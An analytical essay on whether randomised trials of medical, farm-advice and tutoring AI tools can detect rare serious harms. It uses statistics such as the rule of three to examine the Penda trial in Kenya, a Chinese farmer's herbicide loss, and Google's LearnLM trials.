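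The share of patients seen by an officer with the tool varied widely between Penda's clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. Agweyu and colleagues used a statistical model that allows each clinic and each officer to have a different underlying failure rate, so it relies much more on comparisons within clinics. The estimate favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, although each clinic's result was very uncertain.

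The adjusted result deserves more weight, because randomly assigning 103 officers leaves larger imbalances than randomly assigning thousands of patients. Neither result is strong evidence that the tool helped. Agweyu and colleagues had planned for the tool to halve the failure rate, and a reduction of about a quarter is much harder to detect. They attribute the uncertainty partly to a lower failure rate than they had expected, but the rate in the comparison group was 2%, as they had planned for.

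The estimated absolute effect is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. A large average harm is therefore very unlikely. The independent doctors also gave higher ratings to the notes of officers who had the tool, including the diagnoses and treatment plans. A hospital manager could reasonably conclude that the tool does some good on average, or at least little damage. Whether it occasionally does serious damage is a separate question that depends on far fewer cases.

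### How the researchers looked for harm

Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group they were in. If nobody answered, they tried again every day, for up to two weeks after the last patient's follow-up ended. The team also checked clinic records where necessary. A study physician first reviewed each suspected event, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians then decided whether the tool had contributed to it. To classify treatment failures, two panel members separately judged each case from a summary that did not reveal the patient's group, and a third settled any disagreement.

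The researchers had to report every serious adverse event, defined as a death or hospital admission from any cause, within 48 hours of learning of it. The reports went to the sponsor, the ethics committees and a data and safety monitoring board, an independent group that could recommend pausing or stopping the trial. The board held an early review after the first 1,000 patients. Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that the tool was outside its remit.

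This is much better follow-up than a chatbot provider normally has, but it could still have missed some harm. The researchers lost touch with 61 patients in the tool group (1.2%) and 29 in the comparison group (0.6%), and people who have died or are in hospital are less likely to answer the phone. Among the patients they did follow, 14 in the tool group and 17 in the comparison group died or went into hospital. If one in ten of the lost patients in each group had also died or gone into hospital, the total would have been about 20 in each group.

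Follow-up also ended after two weeks, long enough to detect untreated pneumonia but not a missed cancer. For example, officers with the tool classified 50% of the relevant patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes, while officers without it classified 54%. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool had recognised some of these patients as already having diabetes. The difference could also be due to chance, since they tested many outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. But if the tool made officers overlook people at risk, the harm would appear years later.

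The trial also left out some of the patients whom a wrong answer could hurt most. Research assistants excluded anyone who needed emergency stabilisation or immediate referral, anyone whose mental capacity was too impaired to consent, and anyone they could not contact afterwards. Excluding emergencies is understandable, because seeking consent should not delay urgent care, but it means the trial provides little evidence about patients for whom a mistake can be fatal within hours.

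The tool group also included only 64 patients over 55. Even if the tool harmed none of them, the rule of three means the true rate of harm in that age group could plausibly be as high as about 1 in 20. For the 260 babies under one, the same calculation gives about 1 in 87.

### What 14 cases against 17 leave open

The 33 serious adverse events during the study were 27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths. The reviewers concluded that clinicians had managed all of them appropriately and that the tool had caused none. The main analysis included 31 patients who died or were admitted. The other two events may have involved patients whom the analysis excluded, or patients who had more than one event.

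With no related event among 4,693 patients, the highest plausible rate is 3/4,693, or about 1 in 1,560. That calculation treats the patients as independent, but they shared 52 clinical officers. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed a design effect of 1.5 for treatment failure. Dividing 4,693 by 1.5 gives about 3,130 independent patients, which raises the highest plausible rate to about 1 in 1,040. The true design effect for deaths and admissions may be smaller, so the highest plausible rate probably lies between these two figures, or between about 640 and 960 seriously harmed patients per million.

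Both figures assume that the panel judged every case correctly. If it wrongly cleared the tool in one of the 14 cases, the highest plausible rate would be about 1 in 990, even without allowing for shared officers. Such a mistake would be easy to make, because when the tool shows a green light and the officer sends home a child with early meningitis, the reviewer has to guess whether the officer would have done the same without it. An error such as recommending a drug the patient is allergic to is easier to judge because it is visible in the record.

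Comparing the two groups avoids this guesswork because it counts deaths and admissions from any cause. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but with a confidence interval from 0.30 to 1.94. In the comparison group, 17 of 4,654 patients had a serious event, or 3.65 per 1,000. An odds ratio of 1.94 would raise this to about 7.06 per 1,000, or roughly 3,400 extra deaths and admissions per million patients. With an odds ratio of 0.30, the tool would prevent about 2,550 per million.

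The comparison's upper limit of 3,400 harmed patients per million is 34 times an excess of one in 10,000, which is 100 per million. The rate of 3.65 per 1,000 is uncertain because it comes from 17 people. The case review gives a tighter limit of 960 harmed patients per million, but only if the reviewers can recognise harm.

The trial's panel also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts for hazards. It judged 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 11 plainly so, or 4.2% in all. It traced no serious event to a bad alert, perhaps because officers could ignore the alerts. But the panel also judged officers' decisions to follow or disregard the alerts unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Even if many of these were good alerts that officers failed to follow fully, officers who misjudge alerts this often may not reliably reject the bad ones.

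Reviewing red alerts also cannot detect false reassurance, because a tool shows green when it misses a dangerous condition. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues had a panel of physicians review 1,469 records from an earlier period at the same clinics, but they did not examine what later happened to the patients.

### The extension that never happened

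After the monitoring board's first meeting, PATH, the non-profit organisation that sponsored the trial, asked two outside academics it had hired, Jishnu Das and Sam Watson, how much larger the trial would have to be to add a second main outcome, a reduction in serious adverse events. Their simulations showed that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues date this advice to 25 July 2025, nine days after enrolment ended. After discussing the cost and practical difficulty, those involved decided not to extend the trial.

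Bilal Mateen of PATH, a co-author, later gave Michigan Public a figure of about 139,000 people. The story links that figure to treatment failures, but the figure fits deaths and admissions better. By the formula in the previous section, detecting a 23% reduction in deaths and admissions from 3.65 per 1,000 requires about 143,000 patients, before allowing for patients who share an officer. Detecting five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 requires only about 22,000.

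The decision is understandable because the trial enrolled about 114 patients a day, so reaching 100,000 would have taken nearly two and a half years. Every patient needed two phone calls, and by the end the clinics would probably have wanted to replace GPT-4o. The researchers describe their results as a benchmark for a single point in time.

Even the extended trial would have been far too small to detect a rare harm by comparing totals between groups. With a background rate of 3.65 per 1,000, detecting an excess of 1 in 10,000 takes about 5.8 million patients per group.

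But it would have made the case review much more informative. If 50,000 patients had used the tool with no related events, the highest plausible rate would have been about 1 in 16,700, or 1 in 11,100 with the planned design effect. At the rate seen in the trial, the panel would have had about 330 deaths and admissions to examine instead of 33. That would have been a lot of work for six doctors, but possible, and it would not have required a comparison group of the same size. The academics were asked what it would take to prove a benefit, and working out the study size needed to rule out a harm is a different calculation.

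A requirement to test for safety from the start would have made this clearer. If the researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of one extra death or admission per 1,000 patients, they would have needed about 171,000 patients in total, given the comparison group's rate of 3.65 per 1,000 and a design effect of 1.5. They could then have chosen between a larger trial, a looser margin and a more modest claim. Because they set no margin, they had no preset standard for calling the tool safe, and that conclusion depended on how they chose to word it.

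### "Safe" in the abstract and in the news

Agweyu and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the AI assistance "was safe". In the discussion, however, they warn that the trial did not have the power to detect rare severe events, and that the lack of a difference "should not be interpreted as evidence of safety equivalence". They add that uncertainty remains because they had not set a non-inferiority or safety framework in advance.

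"Safe" is accurate if it means that nobody saw the tool cause serious harm during the trial, but many readers will take it to mean that the tool does not cause serious harm, which the trial cannot establish. An abstract has little room for qualifications, but "no related serious events in 4,693 patients" takes hardly more space and lets readers apply the rule of three.

Some of the coverage left out the researchers' warning against concluding that the trial had established the tool's safety. The University of Birmingham's press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, describes the tool as safe and reports no evidence of harm, with similar rates of hospital admission and death. It mentions that a study might need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest effects on these outcomes, from which a careful reader could infer that the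 trial was too small to establish safety, but it omits the warning itself. The trade publication ICT&health reported in *Generative AI improves decision-making in general practice* (2026) that the tool improves decisions "without compromising patient safety".

A story by the US broadcaster NPR, carried by Michigan Public, was more cautious. It quoted Nicholas Okumu, a Kenyan surgeon not involved in the study, who warned that even approved AI can cause harm. The story reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The University of Birmingham's press release instead gave the raw rates, 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without. Read alone, the NPR story suggests that failures fell, while the press release suggests that they rose slightly.

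This wording matters because the tool may soon reach many more patients. Mateen told NPR that he is working to bring it to health systems around the world. PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), a summary published before the results, lists learning whether the tool could safely support health workers as one aim. The trial does not rule out several hundred serious injuries or deaths caused by the tool per million patients, but a ministry that reads "safe" in the abstract may think the trial has settled the question.

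### Chatbots that patients use themselves

At Penda, a trained officer examined the patient and decided what to do with the AI's advice. Someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom at home doesn't have that protection. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study that used written cases, people with a chatbot did no better than the control group at identifying the condition or choosing the right level of care. Studies of chatbots with real patients should therefore look for harm at least as carefully as the Penda trial did, but three of the main ones from 2025 and 2026 did much less to look for it.

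In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot called PreA at two hospitals in western China. Patients chatted with it for about three and a half minutes before seeing a specialist, who received a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The analysis included 2,069 people: 691 who used the chatbot alone, 689 who used it with help from staff, and 689 who did not use it. Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes on average after patients used it alone, compared with 4.41 minutes without it. Patients found communication easier, and doctors found the reports much more useful than the usual ones, which gave only the patient's age and sex.

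None of the trial's outcomes measured patients' health. This is a particular problem because the main benefit, a consultation 76 seconds shorter, could also cause harm. A good summary may save a doctor time, but a doctor who trusts a summary that omits a symptom may not ask the question that would have revealed it. The researchers did find that doctors' notes looked much the same in all groups, which suggests that doctors were not simply copying the chatbot. In a sample of cases, the chatbot's reports disagreed with the doctors' notes 2.8% to 5.7% of the time, depending on whether the researchers compared histories, diagnoses or tests. The researchers would have had to follow those patients to find out which was right.

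*A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which contains the phrase "100% safety compliance", describes a trial of a chatbot called P&P Care with 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces. Everyone in the trial used the chatbot, and randomisation decided only who first watched short videos on how to talk to it. The videos improved people's awareness of their health needs, as assessed from their conversations. The researchers had wanted to compare the chatbot with ordinary care, but there were too few doctors, and many did not want their consultations recorded.

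The 100% refers to the chatbot's answers, which both software and people checked. The researchers collected 21,202 turns of conversation and report no unsafe answers and no hallucinations (invented facts). Nobody followed the participants to see what they did next, so this is evidence about hazards rather than harm. The perfect score is a little hard to believe. The Penda panel judged 4.2% of red alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Red alerts involve more difficult cases than most conversations, but a review of thousands of answers that finds no errors may have used a lenient standard. P&P Care also passes every answer through a safety filter and a hallucination detector before showing it, so a second automatic check of the same kind would tend to miss the same mistakes.

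Google's chatbot AMIE had the closest supervision. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic. The study had no comparison group, so it was not a randomised trial. A doctor watched every conversation live through screen sharing and was told to step in if the patient seemed likely to harm themselves or others, became very distressed, asked to stop, or was at risk of harm from the advice. No doctor had to stop a conversation.

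The doctors spoke up three times. One asked about symptoms and ruled out an emergency, another explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and the third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. After every conversation, the doctor also went over it with the patient and corrected any errors. The study therefore tested AMIE together with a doctor, and a company that releases the chatbot without one cannot rely on the same result.

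Halfway through, the team also switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because the chatbot had become slow, so only about 50 patients used each model. If the two models make dangerous mistakes at different rates, their results can't be pooled, and up to about 6% of each model's conversations could plausibly need stopping.

The table shows what rates of harm each study's safety result could rule out, based on applying the rule of three to the number of people who received the AI's help.

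| Study | People who received the AI's help | Safety result | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agweyu and colleagues | 4,693 | No death or admission judged related to the tool | 1 in 1,560, or 1 in 1,040 with the planned design effect |
| Tao and colleagues | 1,380 | No health outcome measured | No limit |
| Li and colleagues | 2,113 | No answer judged unsafe | 1 in 704 users given an unsafe answer; no limit for harm |
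| Brodeur and colleagues | 100 | No conversation stopped by the supervising doctor | 1 in 33 conversations; no limit for unsupervised use |

Together, the four studies gave AI help to 8,286 people. Even if the four tools were equally safe, and every study had followed patients as carefully as the Penda trial and found no related harm, the highest plausible rate of such harm would be about 1 in 2,760.

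The choice of patients limits these studies as much as their size does. Tao and colleagues excluded people with psychological disorders. Brodeur and colleagues excluded patients with mental health complaints and those known to be pregnant, and clinic staff had already established that nobody needed emergency care. Two of the 114 people who started a conversation with AMIE still had an excluded problem, because they wanted to discuss something other than the recorded reason for their visit.

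Everyone in the AMIE study in Boston also already had an appointment, had passed a triage check and would see a doctor within days. The most dangerous mistake a health chatbot can make is probably to tell someone with a heart attack or a serious infection to stay at home and wait, and that could hardly have happened to these patients. In the survey by Kikuchi and colleagues, 15% of American adults use chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor at all, and they have had no such check.

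## Randomised trials of farm advice chatbots

No research team appears to have published results from a randomised trial of a farm chatbot yet, and the trials now under way would probably miss a loss like that of Wu, a 67-year-old farmer from Chuzhou in eastern China. On 10 July 2026 Wu asked a chatbot how to deal with weeds and insects in his sesame. He had used it for about a year to decide when to spray and fertilise, and after some early doubts had come to rely on it completely. It gave him a plan for spraying two herbicides and two insecticides by drone. The next day his seedlings were dying faster than the weeds, and he lost about 10 hectares (25 acres) of them.

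### How good the evidence is in the sesame case

The fullest account is 凤凰网's *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), a Chinese news site's reprint of a report by Litchi News. The reporter read Wu's chat log and found the herbicide plan in it. Of the two herbicides, haloxyfop-P kills grasses and fomesafen kills broadleaf weeds in soybean fields. Sesame is also a broadleaf plant, and a local pesticide dealer told the reporter that nobody should spray fomesafen on it. Agricultural technicians said farmers can use fomesafen around some other crops if they aim it at the weeds, but spraying a whole field is sure to kill the crop.

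The log had a small-print warning at the top that the AI's answers might be wrong and needed checking. Wu said he had never noticed it, and that a one-sentence warning in the answer itself would have stopped him. The company's customer service replied that the software has no knowledge base of its own and combines public information from the internet.

Everything known about the case comes from press reports, most of which repeat Litchi News, and some details are uncertain. Asia Business Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds* attributes the estimated loss of 150,000 yuan (a little over $20,000) to Chinese media. The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer’s entire sesame crop* (2026) reports that technicians inspected the fields, but the Litchi report mentions only their comments on the herbicide. Nobody has publicly confirmed which chatbot Wu used, according to the AI Incident Database's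 *Incident 1654*, so outsiders can't find out how many other sesame growers got the same answer.

Even so, the chatbot's advice very probably caused the loss. Its recommendation of the wrong herbicide is in the log, that herbicide is known to kill this kind of plant, and the plants died within a day. Few harms from farm advice will be this easy to trace.

### Poisoned farmers, dead animals and debt

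If a chatbot gives the wrong pesticide dose or doesn't mention gloves and a mask, the person spraying could be poisoned. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* reports that farmers also ask FarmerChat about sick animals. A wrong diagnosis could let a disease spread through a herd before anyone calls a vet. A farmer who borrows to buy recommended fertiliser may be left with the debt if the rains fail. eTrade for all also names legal violations as a risk, which could happen if a chatbot recommends a banned pesticide.

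Some damage also lasts beyond the season. The agriculture department of Heilongjiang, a province in north-eastern China, advises farmers not to plant maize, rice, potatoes, vegetables and several other crops for a year on land that has had a high dose of fomesafen (黑龙江省农业农村厅, *2025年春耕备耕植保工作要点*, 2025). A farmer in Wu's position could lose next year's income too.

FarmerChat has better safeguards than the software Wu used seems to have had. *Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang’ombe and colleagues, 2024) reports that it drew its answers from documents vetted by experts, including a table of banned products. But that table wouldn't have protected Wu's sesame, because fomesafen is legal on soybeans. The software has to check each product against the crop and the method of spraying. Users could also rate answers with a thumbs-up or a star rating, but Wu would presumably have rated his plan highly before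 he saw the damage the next morning.

### The trials in Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria

The larger of two FarmerChat trials is in Nakuru County, Kenya. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate et al., 2025) describes the plan to study 3,000 households, five in each of 600 villages. The trial has a 2×2 design in which households in 150 villages get the chatbot, 150 get a short video of a local farmer meant to raise viewers' aspirations, 150 get both, and 150 get neither. In total, 1,500 households get the chatbot and 1,500 do not.

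The trial covers two growing seasons and runs until March 2027. Its primary outcomes are access to and use of farming advice, knowledge and adoption of good practices, and farmers' ability to make decisions. Harvests, income and food security are secondary outcomes, and no listed outcome is specifically about harm. As of December 2026, the team had not published results or an analysis plan, and had not filled in the smallest effect the trial could detect on the registration form.

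In April 2026 the team added user meetings to the trial, according to its entry in the AEA RCT Registry. In 100 of the 300 chatbot villages, users will meet to share their experiences and give feedback to Digital Green. These meetings may be the team's best chance of hearing about a ruined crop, because other users in the village will attend as well as the households in the study. But some farmers may not want to complain in front of the developer, and villages without the chatbot have no such meetings where farmers could report a dealer's bad advice.

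The other FarmerChat trial covers about 2,600 households in 317 Ethiopian villages. In some villages only the government's farm advisers learn to use the app, and in others they also introduce it to farmers. AEA RCT Registry's *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026) calculates that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a change in average farm revenue of about 21%. If the app's only effect were to destroy harvests, it would have to wipe out the revenue of about one farm in five to lower the average by that much.

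*AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* (Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo, 2026) describes an ongoing trial in northern Nigeria of how a chatbot should talk about risk. The researchers assigned 240 villages, with 1,680 maize-growing households, to four equal groups. One group's chatbot gives a single estimate of what fertiliser will earn. The other three groups get a version that describes a range of possible harvests and prices. One of these three also watches a short video about risk, and another plays an investment game with real payoffs.

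Since every group has a chatbot, the trial can't show whether farmers would be better off without one. It is still relevant to harm, because following an estimate that is right on average can ruin a farmer in a bad year. Suppose fertiliser costs $100 and adds $180 to the harvest in four seasons out of five, but nothing in the fifth. The average gain is $44, but a farmer who borrowed the money will owe $100 after the bad season. Poorer farmers who hear about that risk might buy less fertiliser. Average returns would then fall even though fewer farmers got into debt. Chamberlin and colleagues will measure yields and gross margins, so they could compare the worst results in each group as well as the averages. Debt isn't among their registered outcomes.

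Another team is piloting a WhatsApp chatbot in Kenya until January 2027, before a full trial, according to J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders*. The team still has time to add questions about harm.

### What a human advice service achieved

The closest large trial with results tested a phone service in Odisha, in eastern India, that relied on human agronomists. Cole, Goldberg and colleagues offered the service to half of the 13,675 rice farmers they recruited (*The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, 2025). Farmers received recorded advice every week and could phone in questions, though only 4% did so in the first season. In follow-up surveys, farmers with the service reported harvests about 4% larger on average than those without it.

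In the second year, the researchers also asked about lost crops. Farmers with the service were less likely to report losing more than half their rice, and in areas with too little rain, such losses were 21% less common. Three of the four authors have ties to the non-profit that developed the service, but they registered their analysis in advance and checked the survey results against satellite images.

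The Odisha trial is good evidence that farm advice can prevent severe losses, but much weaker evidence about how often a chatbot makes dangerous mistakes. Most of the advice in Odisha was sent in messages that government agronomists regularly reviewed, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer to each question.

*Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* (Walters, 2026) reports on a University of Nebraska study of AI advice. ChatGPT's decisions produced above-average yields, but profitability still depended on human expertise, a result that a trial measuring only yields would have missed.

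### One destroyed crop among 1,500 households

Suppose that bad advice from the chatbot destroys one crop in 5,000 each season. Among the 1,500 Kenyan households that have the chatbot, the expected number of destroyed crops is 1,500/5,000, or 0.3 per season. The chance of at least one destroyed crop is 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^1,500, or about 26%, in one season and about 45% over both seasons. If a million farmers used the same chatbot, its bad advice would destroy about 200 crops each season.

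If the researchers checked every household after one season and found no crop lost to bad advice, the rate of such losses could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 500 by the rule of three, or 2,000 lost crops per million users. The trial has only five households per village, which limits the effect of shared errors. But all 600 villages are in one county, so the trial can't detect mistakes in advice about crops that nobody grows there.

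Much larger trials of farm advice are possible. Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues (2022) combined six trials of text-message advice in Kenya and Rwanda, with data on more than 156,000 people. If half of them had used a chatbot that ruined the crop of one user in 5,000, about 16 people would have lost a crop. The researchers could include so many people because they used existing records of what farmers bought instead of visiting every farmer. Those records help show whether farmers followed the advice, but not what happened to their crops.

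### Why researchers might not recognise the case

Even if the Kenyan trial includes one farmer like Wu, the researchers would have to distinguish that farmer's loss from many others. iAfrica describes a Malawian farmer, Alex Maere, whose maize harvest fell from 850 kilograms to 8 after a cyclone. He started using a chatbot afterwards, and its advice to grow potatoes as well helped him recover. If he had been using it in a trial before the storm, researchers would have recorded a chatbot user losing almost all his maize, even though the storm caused the loss.

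If one household in ten would lose its crop each season even without the chatbot, the Kenyan researchers can expect about 150 losses in each arm of the trial, and one more caused by the chatbot would not stand out. Wu's loss was obvious because his plants died overnight, but a farmer who sprays the wrong product for a pest may see only what looks like ordinary pest damage.

Surveys usually take place months after any harm. In early 2023, Cole and colleagues asked farmers about the 2022 monsoon season. By then, a farmer who lost seedlings in July might have replanted with something else and would report a poor season instead of a destroyed crop. About a fifth of the farmers due for follow-up completed neither of the two surveys. If the Kenyan team also misses a fifth of its households, its chance of finding even one case in a season falls from 26% to 21%. If its questions also reveal only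 half of the cases in the households it reaches, the chance falls to 11%.

Averages would hide the loss even if the survey recorded it correctly. One destroyed harvest among 1,500 reduces the average by about 0.07%. Cole and colleagues designed their much larger trial to detect a 3% change in yield, equivalent to 45 destroyed harvests among 1,500. They also replaced the lowest 2.5% of profits with the value at the 2.5% mark, a common way to stop a few extreme figures from distorting an average. Among 1,500 households, that would make roughly the 37 worst results look less severe, including those from destroyed harvests.

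Satellite images avoid the problem of missed interviews, but the Odisha team used them to track only each farmer's main rice plot, which made up less than 15% of the land the average farmer cultivated. If bad advice had killed the rice in another plot, the images would not have shown the loss.

Measures of adoption could even count the mistake as a success. In Odisha, pesticide use was one of the practices that became more common. If surveyors asked only whether a farmer used a recommended type of product, and not which one or on what crop, they would count Wu as having adopted the practice.

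### Questions that would find it

60 Decibels came close to asking the right question in its survey for Digital Green, *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations*. Interviewers spoke to 450 Kenyan FarmerChat users. They had each farmer's last three questions from the app's records and asked what the farmer had done as a result. They didn't see the chatbot's answers, so they couldn't prompt farmers with them. Of the farmers, 96% remembered at least one question and 66% said they had acted on the answer. Of those who said they had acted, 80% described something that at least partly matched the recommendation.

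The survey should also ask users what happened to their crop. Its most striking result is that 99% of them find the advice trustworthy, but Wu would probably have said the same until 10 July.

A trial team could ask both groups the questions below, ideally in a short monthly phone call during the season.

| Harm | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Lost crop | Did you lose all or most of any plot? When did the plants start to die, and what had you put on them in the two weeks before? |
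| Poisoning | Did anyone fall ill within a day of handling or spraying a pesticide? Did they need a clinic or hospital? |
| Livestock deaths | Did any animal die after a treatment or a change of feed? |
| Debt | Did you borrow to buy something an adviser recommended? Have you had to sell land or animals to repay it? |
| Any of these | What was the last advice you followed, where did it come from, and what happened afterwards? |

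An agronomist could then check each serious loss against the chat log, as the panel of doctors did with patients' records in the Penda trial. About 150 lost crops per group each season would be few enough to review, especially since a single flood or drought would explain many of them. The team should also publish the number of total losses in each group alongside the average yield.

Better questions would let the researchers recognise a case, but wouldn't raise the 26% chance that one occurs. For a 95% chance of at least one case, they would need to follow about 15,000 households for a season. Recruiting only the farmers most at risk would reduce that number. If one user in 20 asks about herbicides and all the destroyed crops belong to those users, 750 such users would be enough. The Kenyan trial would include only about 75, but Digital Green could use the app's records to find 750 among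 its other users.

### Dealers and neighbours ruin crops too

Defenders of farm chatbots can fairly say that farmers already get bad advice. Most farmers in the Odisha trial named other farmers and pesticide or seed dealers as their main source of information. Government advisers in India are 22 times more likely to reach large farmers than those with less than a hectare, according to Pethe. If dealers' advice ruined one crop in 2,000 and a chatbot's ruined one in 5,000, moving a million farmers from dealers to the chatbot would save 300 crops a season.

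The argument is sound, but nobody seems to have the numbers to support it. It also assumes that the chatbot replaces the dealer. In the 60 Decibels survey, 87% of users said they had no good alternative to FarmerChat, so many of them may otherwise have relied on their own judgement. Others will still buy their chemicals from a dealer, who may catch the chatbot's mistake. The dealer who spoke to Litchi News knew that fomesafen would kill sesame, so asking a dealer might have saved Wu's crop.

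To compare chatbots with dealers, researchers would need to know how often farmers act on advice from each source, and how many of those farmers then lose a crop because of it. They would have to define a lost crop the same way for both. Chat logs make a chatbot's mistakes easier to prove, because a dealer's advice is usually spoken and soon forgotten. Researchers would therefore have to ask farmers about all advice soon after they receive it, and agronomists would have to judge the losses without knowing where the advice came from.

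Even if the agronomists classified every loss correctly, a trial would need about 61,000 farmers per group to distinguish a rate of one in 2,000 from one in 5,000 with the usual 80% power. No trial of a farm chatbot is close to that size, although mass advice programmes released in waves could be.

A smaller study could compare hazards instead. Researchers could send people posing as sesame growers to ask a few hundred dealers Wu's question, and put the same question to several chatbots in different wordings. Within weeks, they could find out whether dealers or chatbots are more likely to recommend fomesafen, though not how many crops the advice from either destroys.

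## Randomised trials of AI tutors

Researchers can measure the effects of an AI tutor more easily than those of a farm or health chatbot, because nearly every pupil can take the same test and most will be in the same classroom a term later. Test scores can show whether a tutor teaches badly, but they can miss other harms. If a pupil mentions violence at home and the tutor replies with another maths question, the pupil may do no worse in the test. Google's trials with partners in the UK and Sierra Leone provide useful evidence about learning but very little about this kind of harm.

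### No harmful messages in 3,617 drafts

In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and the online maths platform Eedi describe a seven-week trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. When they got a question wrong, 91 of the pupils received a pre-written hint and the other 74 chatted with a tutor. For each chat, the platform randomly chose either a human tutor or LearnLM, a model that Google had trained further for teaching. Seventeen qualified teachers read every message LearnLM drafted and could approve, edit or replace it before the pupil saw it.

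After a chat with LearnLM, pupils answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a human tutor alone. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 points in the human tutors' favour to 12.4 points in LearnLM's. LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages, in which the team reports no harmful content and five factual errors. The errors were minor, such as misquoting a pupil's answer about probability and putting the Chinese word for "triangle" into an English sentence.

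Finding no harmful drafts among 3,617 means, by the rule of three, that up to about 1 in 1,200 could still be harmful. But those drafts came from chats with at most 74 pupils, about 49 drafts per pupil, and whether a dangerous situation arises depends mostly on the pupil. If none of the 74 received a harmful draft, the share of pupils who would receive one could still be as high as 4%. Dividing by all 165 pupils gives about 2%, but 91 of them were never offered LearnLM. A rate of 4% would mean 800 of the 20,000 students in Estonia's pilot year.

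The figure of 1 in 1,200 also depends on who checked which messages. During the trial, the supervising teachers approved 2,691 drafts unchanged, and their decision to send these drafts was the only check on them. After the trial, reviewers went back over the other 926, which the teachers had edited or rewritten. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the edits by purpose, researchers refined the categories, and two expert tutors checked each pair of original and edited messages. The zero and the five both come from this later review.

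That is a reasonable check for openly harmful content, since a qualified teacher is unlikely to approve an insult or a sexual remark. It is weaker for factual errors. All five errors were in messages that a teacher had already changed, so the count would not include a mistake that a busy teacher approved. The team divides the five by all 3,617 drafts to get 0.1%, but the rate was 0.5% among the 926 drafts that reviewers went back over. If only those 926 count as reviewed for harm, the highest plausible rate of harmful messages is about 1 in 309.

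### What the supervising teachers changed

Like the doctors in the AMIE study, the teachers were part of the system being tested, so "safely" in the title doesn't apply to LearnLM on its own. Without the teachers, pupils would have received all 926 of those drafts as written. Most would have done no damage, because the teachers usually changed the pace or tone, often to let a pupil who had understood move on.

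The drafts also cannot show exactly what LearnLM would have written unsupervised. When a teacher rewrote a message, the pupil replied to the teacher's version, so LearnLM's next draft continued a conversation that the teacher had steered. A chatbot that annoys or misunderstands a pupil at the start may do worse later, and the teachers prevented much of that.

This matters most if a pupil brings up something serious. In its published instructions, the team told LearnLM that if a pupil went off topic, it should acknowledge the concern and perhaps use simple questions to get the pupil "back on track". The instructions also covered rudeness but did not mention abuse or self-harm. A teacher who saw a worrying message would probably have ignored LearnLM's draft and followed the school's procedures, but an unsupervised AI tutor with the same instructions might have steered the pupil back to the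 lesson.

Schools that adopt AI tutors to save money will want each teacher to supervise more pupils, or will want no supervision at all. In the team's survey, 14 of the 17 teachers said the most useful thing about LearnLM was that they could support several pupils at once. Each extra chat leaves a teacher less time to read each draft, so a safety result from teachers supervising a few chats may not hold when they supervise many. The model has also changed since the trial, which used a version of LearnLM based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The team advises anyone repeating the trial to use Gemini 2.5 Pro.

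### 113,344 messages in Sierra Leone

In the Sierra Leone trial, nobody approved Gemini's messages before pupils saw them. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by the LearnLM team and the education organisation Fab AI, covers 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms at 12 schools. Half the classrooms, chosen at random, used Guided Learning in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. This Gemini setting asks leading questions instead of giving answers. Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488), enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th.

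Neither the main text nor the 38-page appendix reports a safety outcome. The trial's registration, *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga, 2025), lists maths achievement as the primary outcome and leaves the field for secondary outcomes blank. Google DeepMind's announcement of the result, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), appeared under the heading "Responsibility & Safety" but mentions no measure of harm either.

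The researchers had the data to look for hazards. They recorded all 113,344 messages and used another Gemini model to classify them by whether the conversation was about maths, what the pupil wanted and how Gemini responded. Conversations about maths accounted for 97.4% of the messages, and the report doesn't describe the other 2,900 or so. Reading those would not have been enough to find every hazard, because the model judged whole conversations. A long exchange about ratios would count as on topic even if it included one sentence about a beating at home.

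After the trial, the researchers held focus groups with teachers, who might have noticed a problem. They sorted the teachers' remarks under 43 headings, including one for fears that the tablets would be stolen, but none of the headings concerns pupils' welfare. Each school also had a field monitor who could report urgent problems, but the monitors' listed duties were to log things like absent teachers, cancelled lessons and use of Gemini in the wrong classroom.

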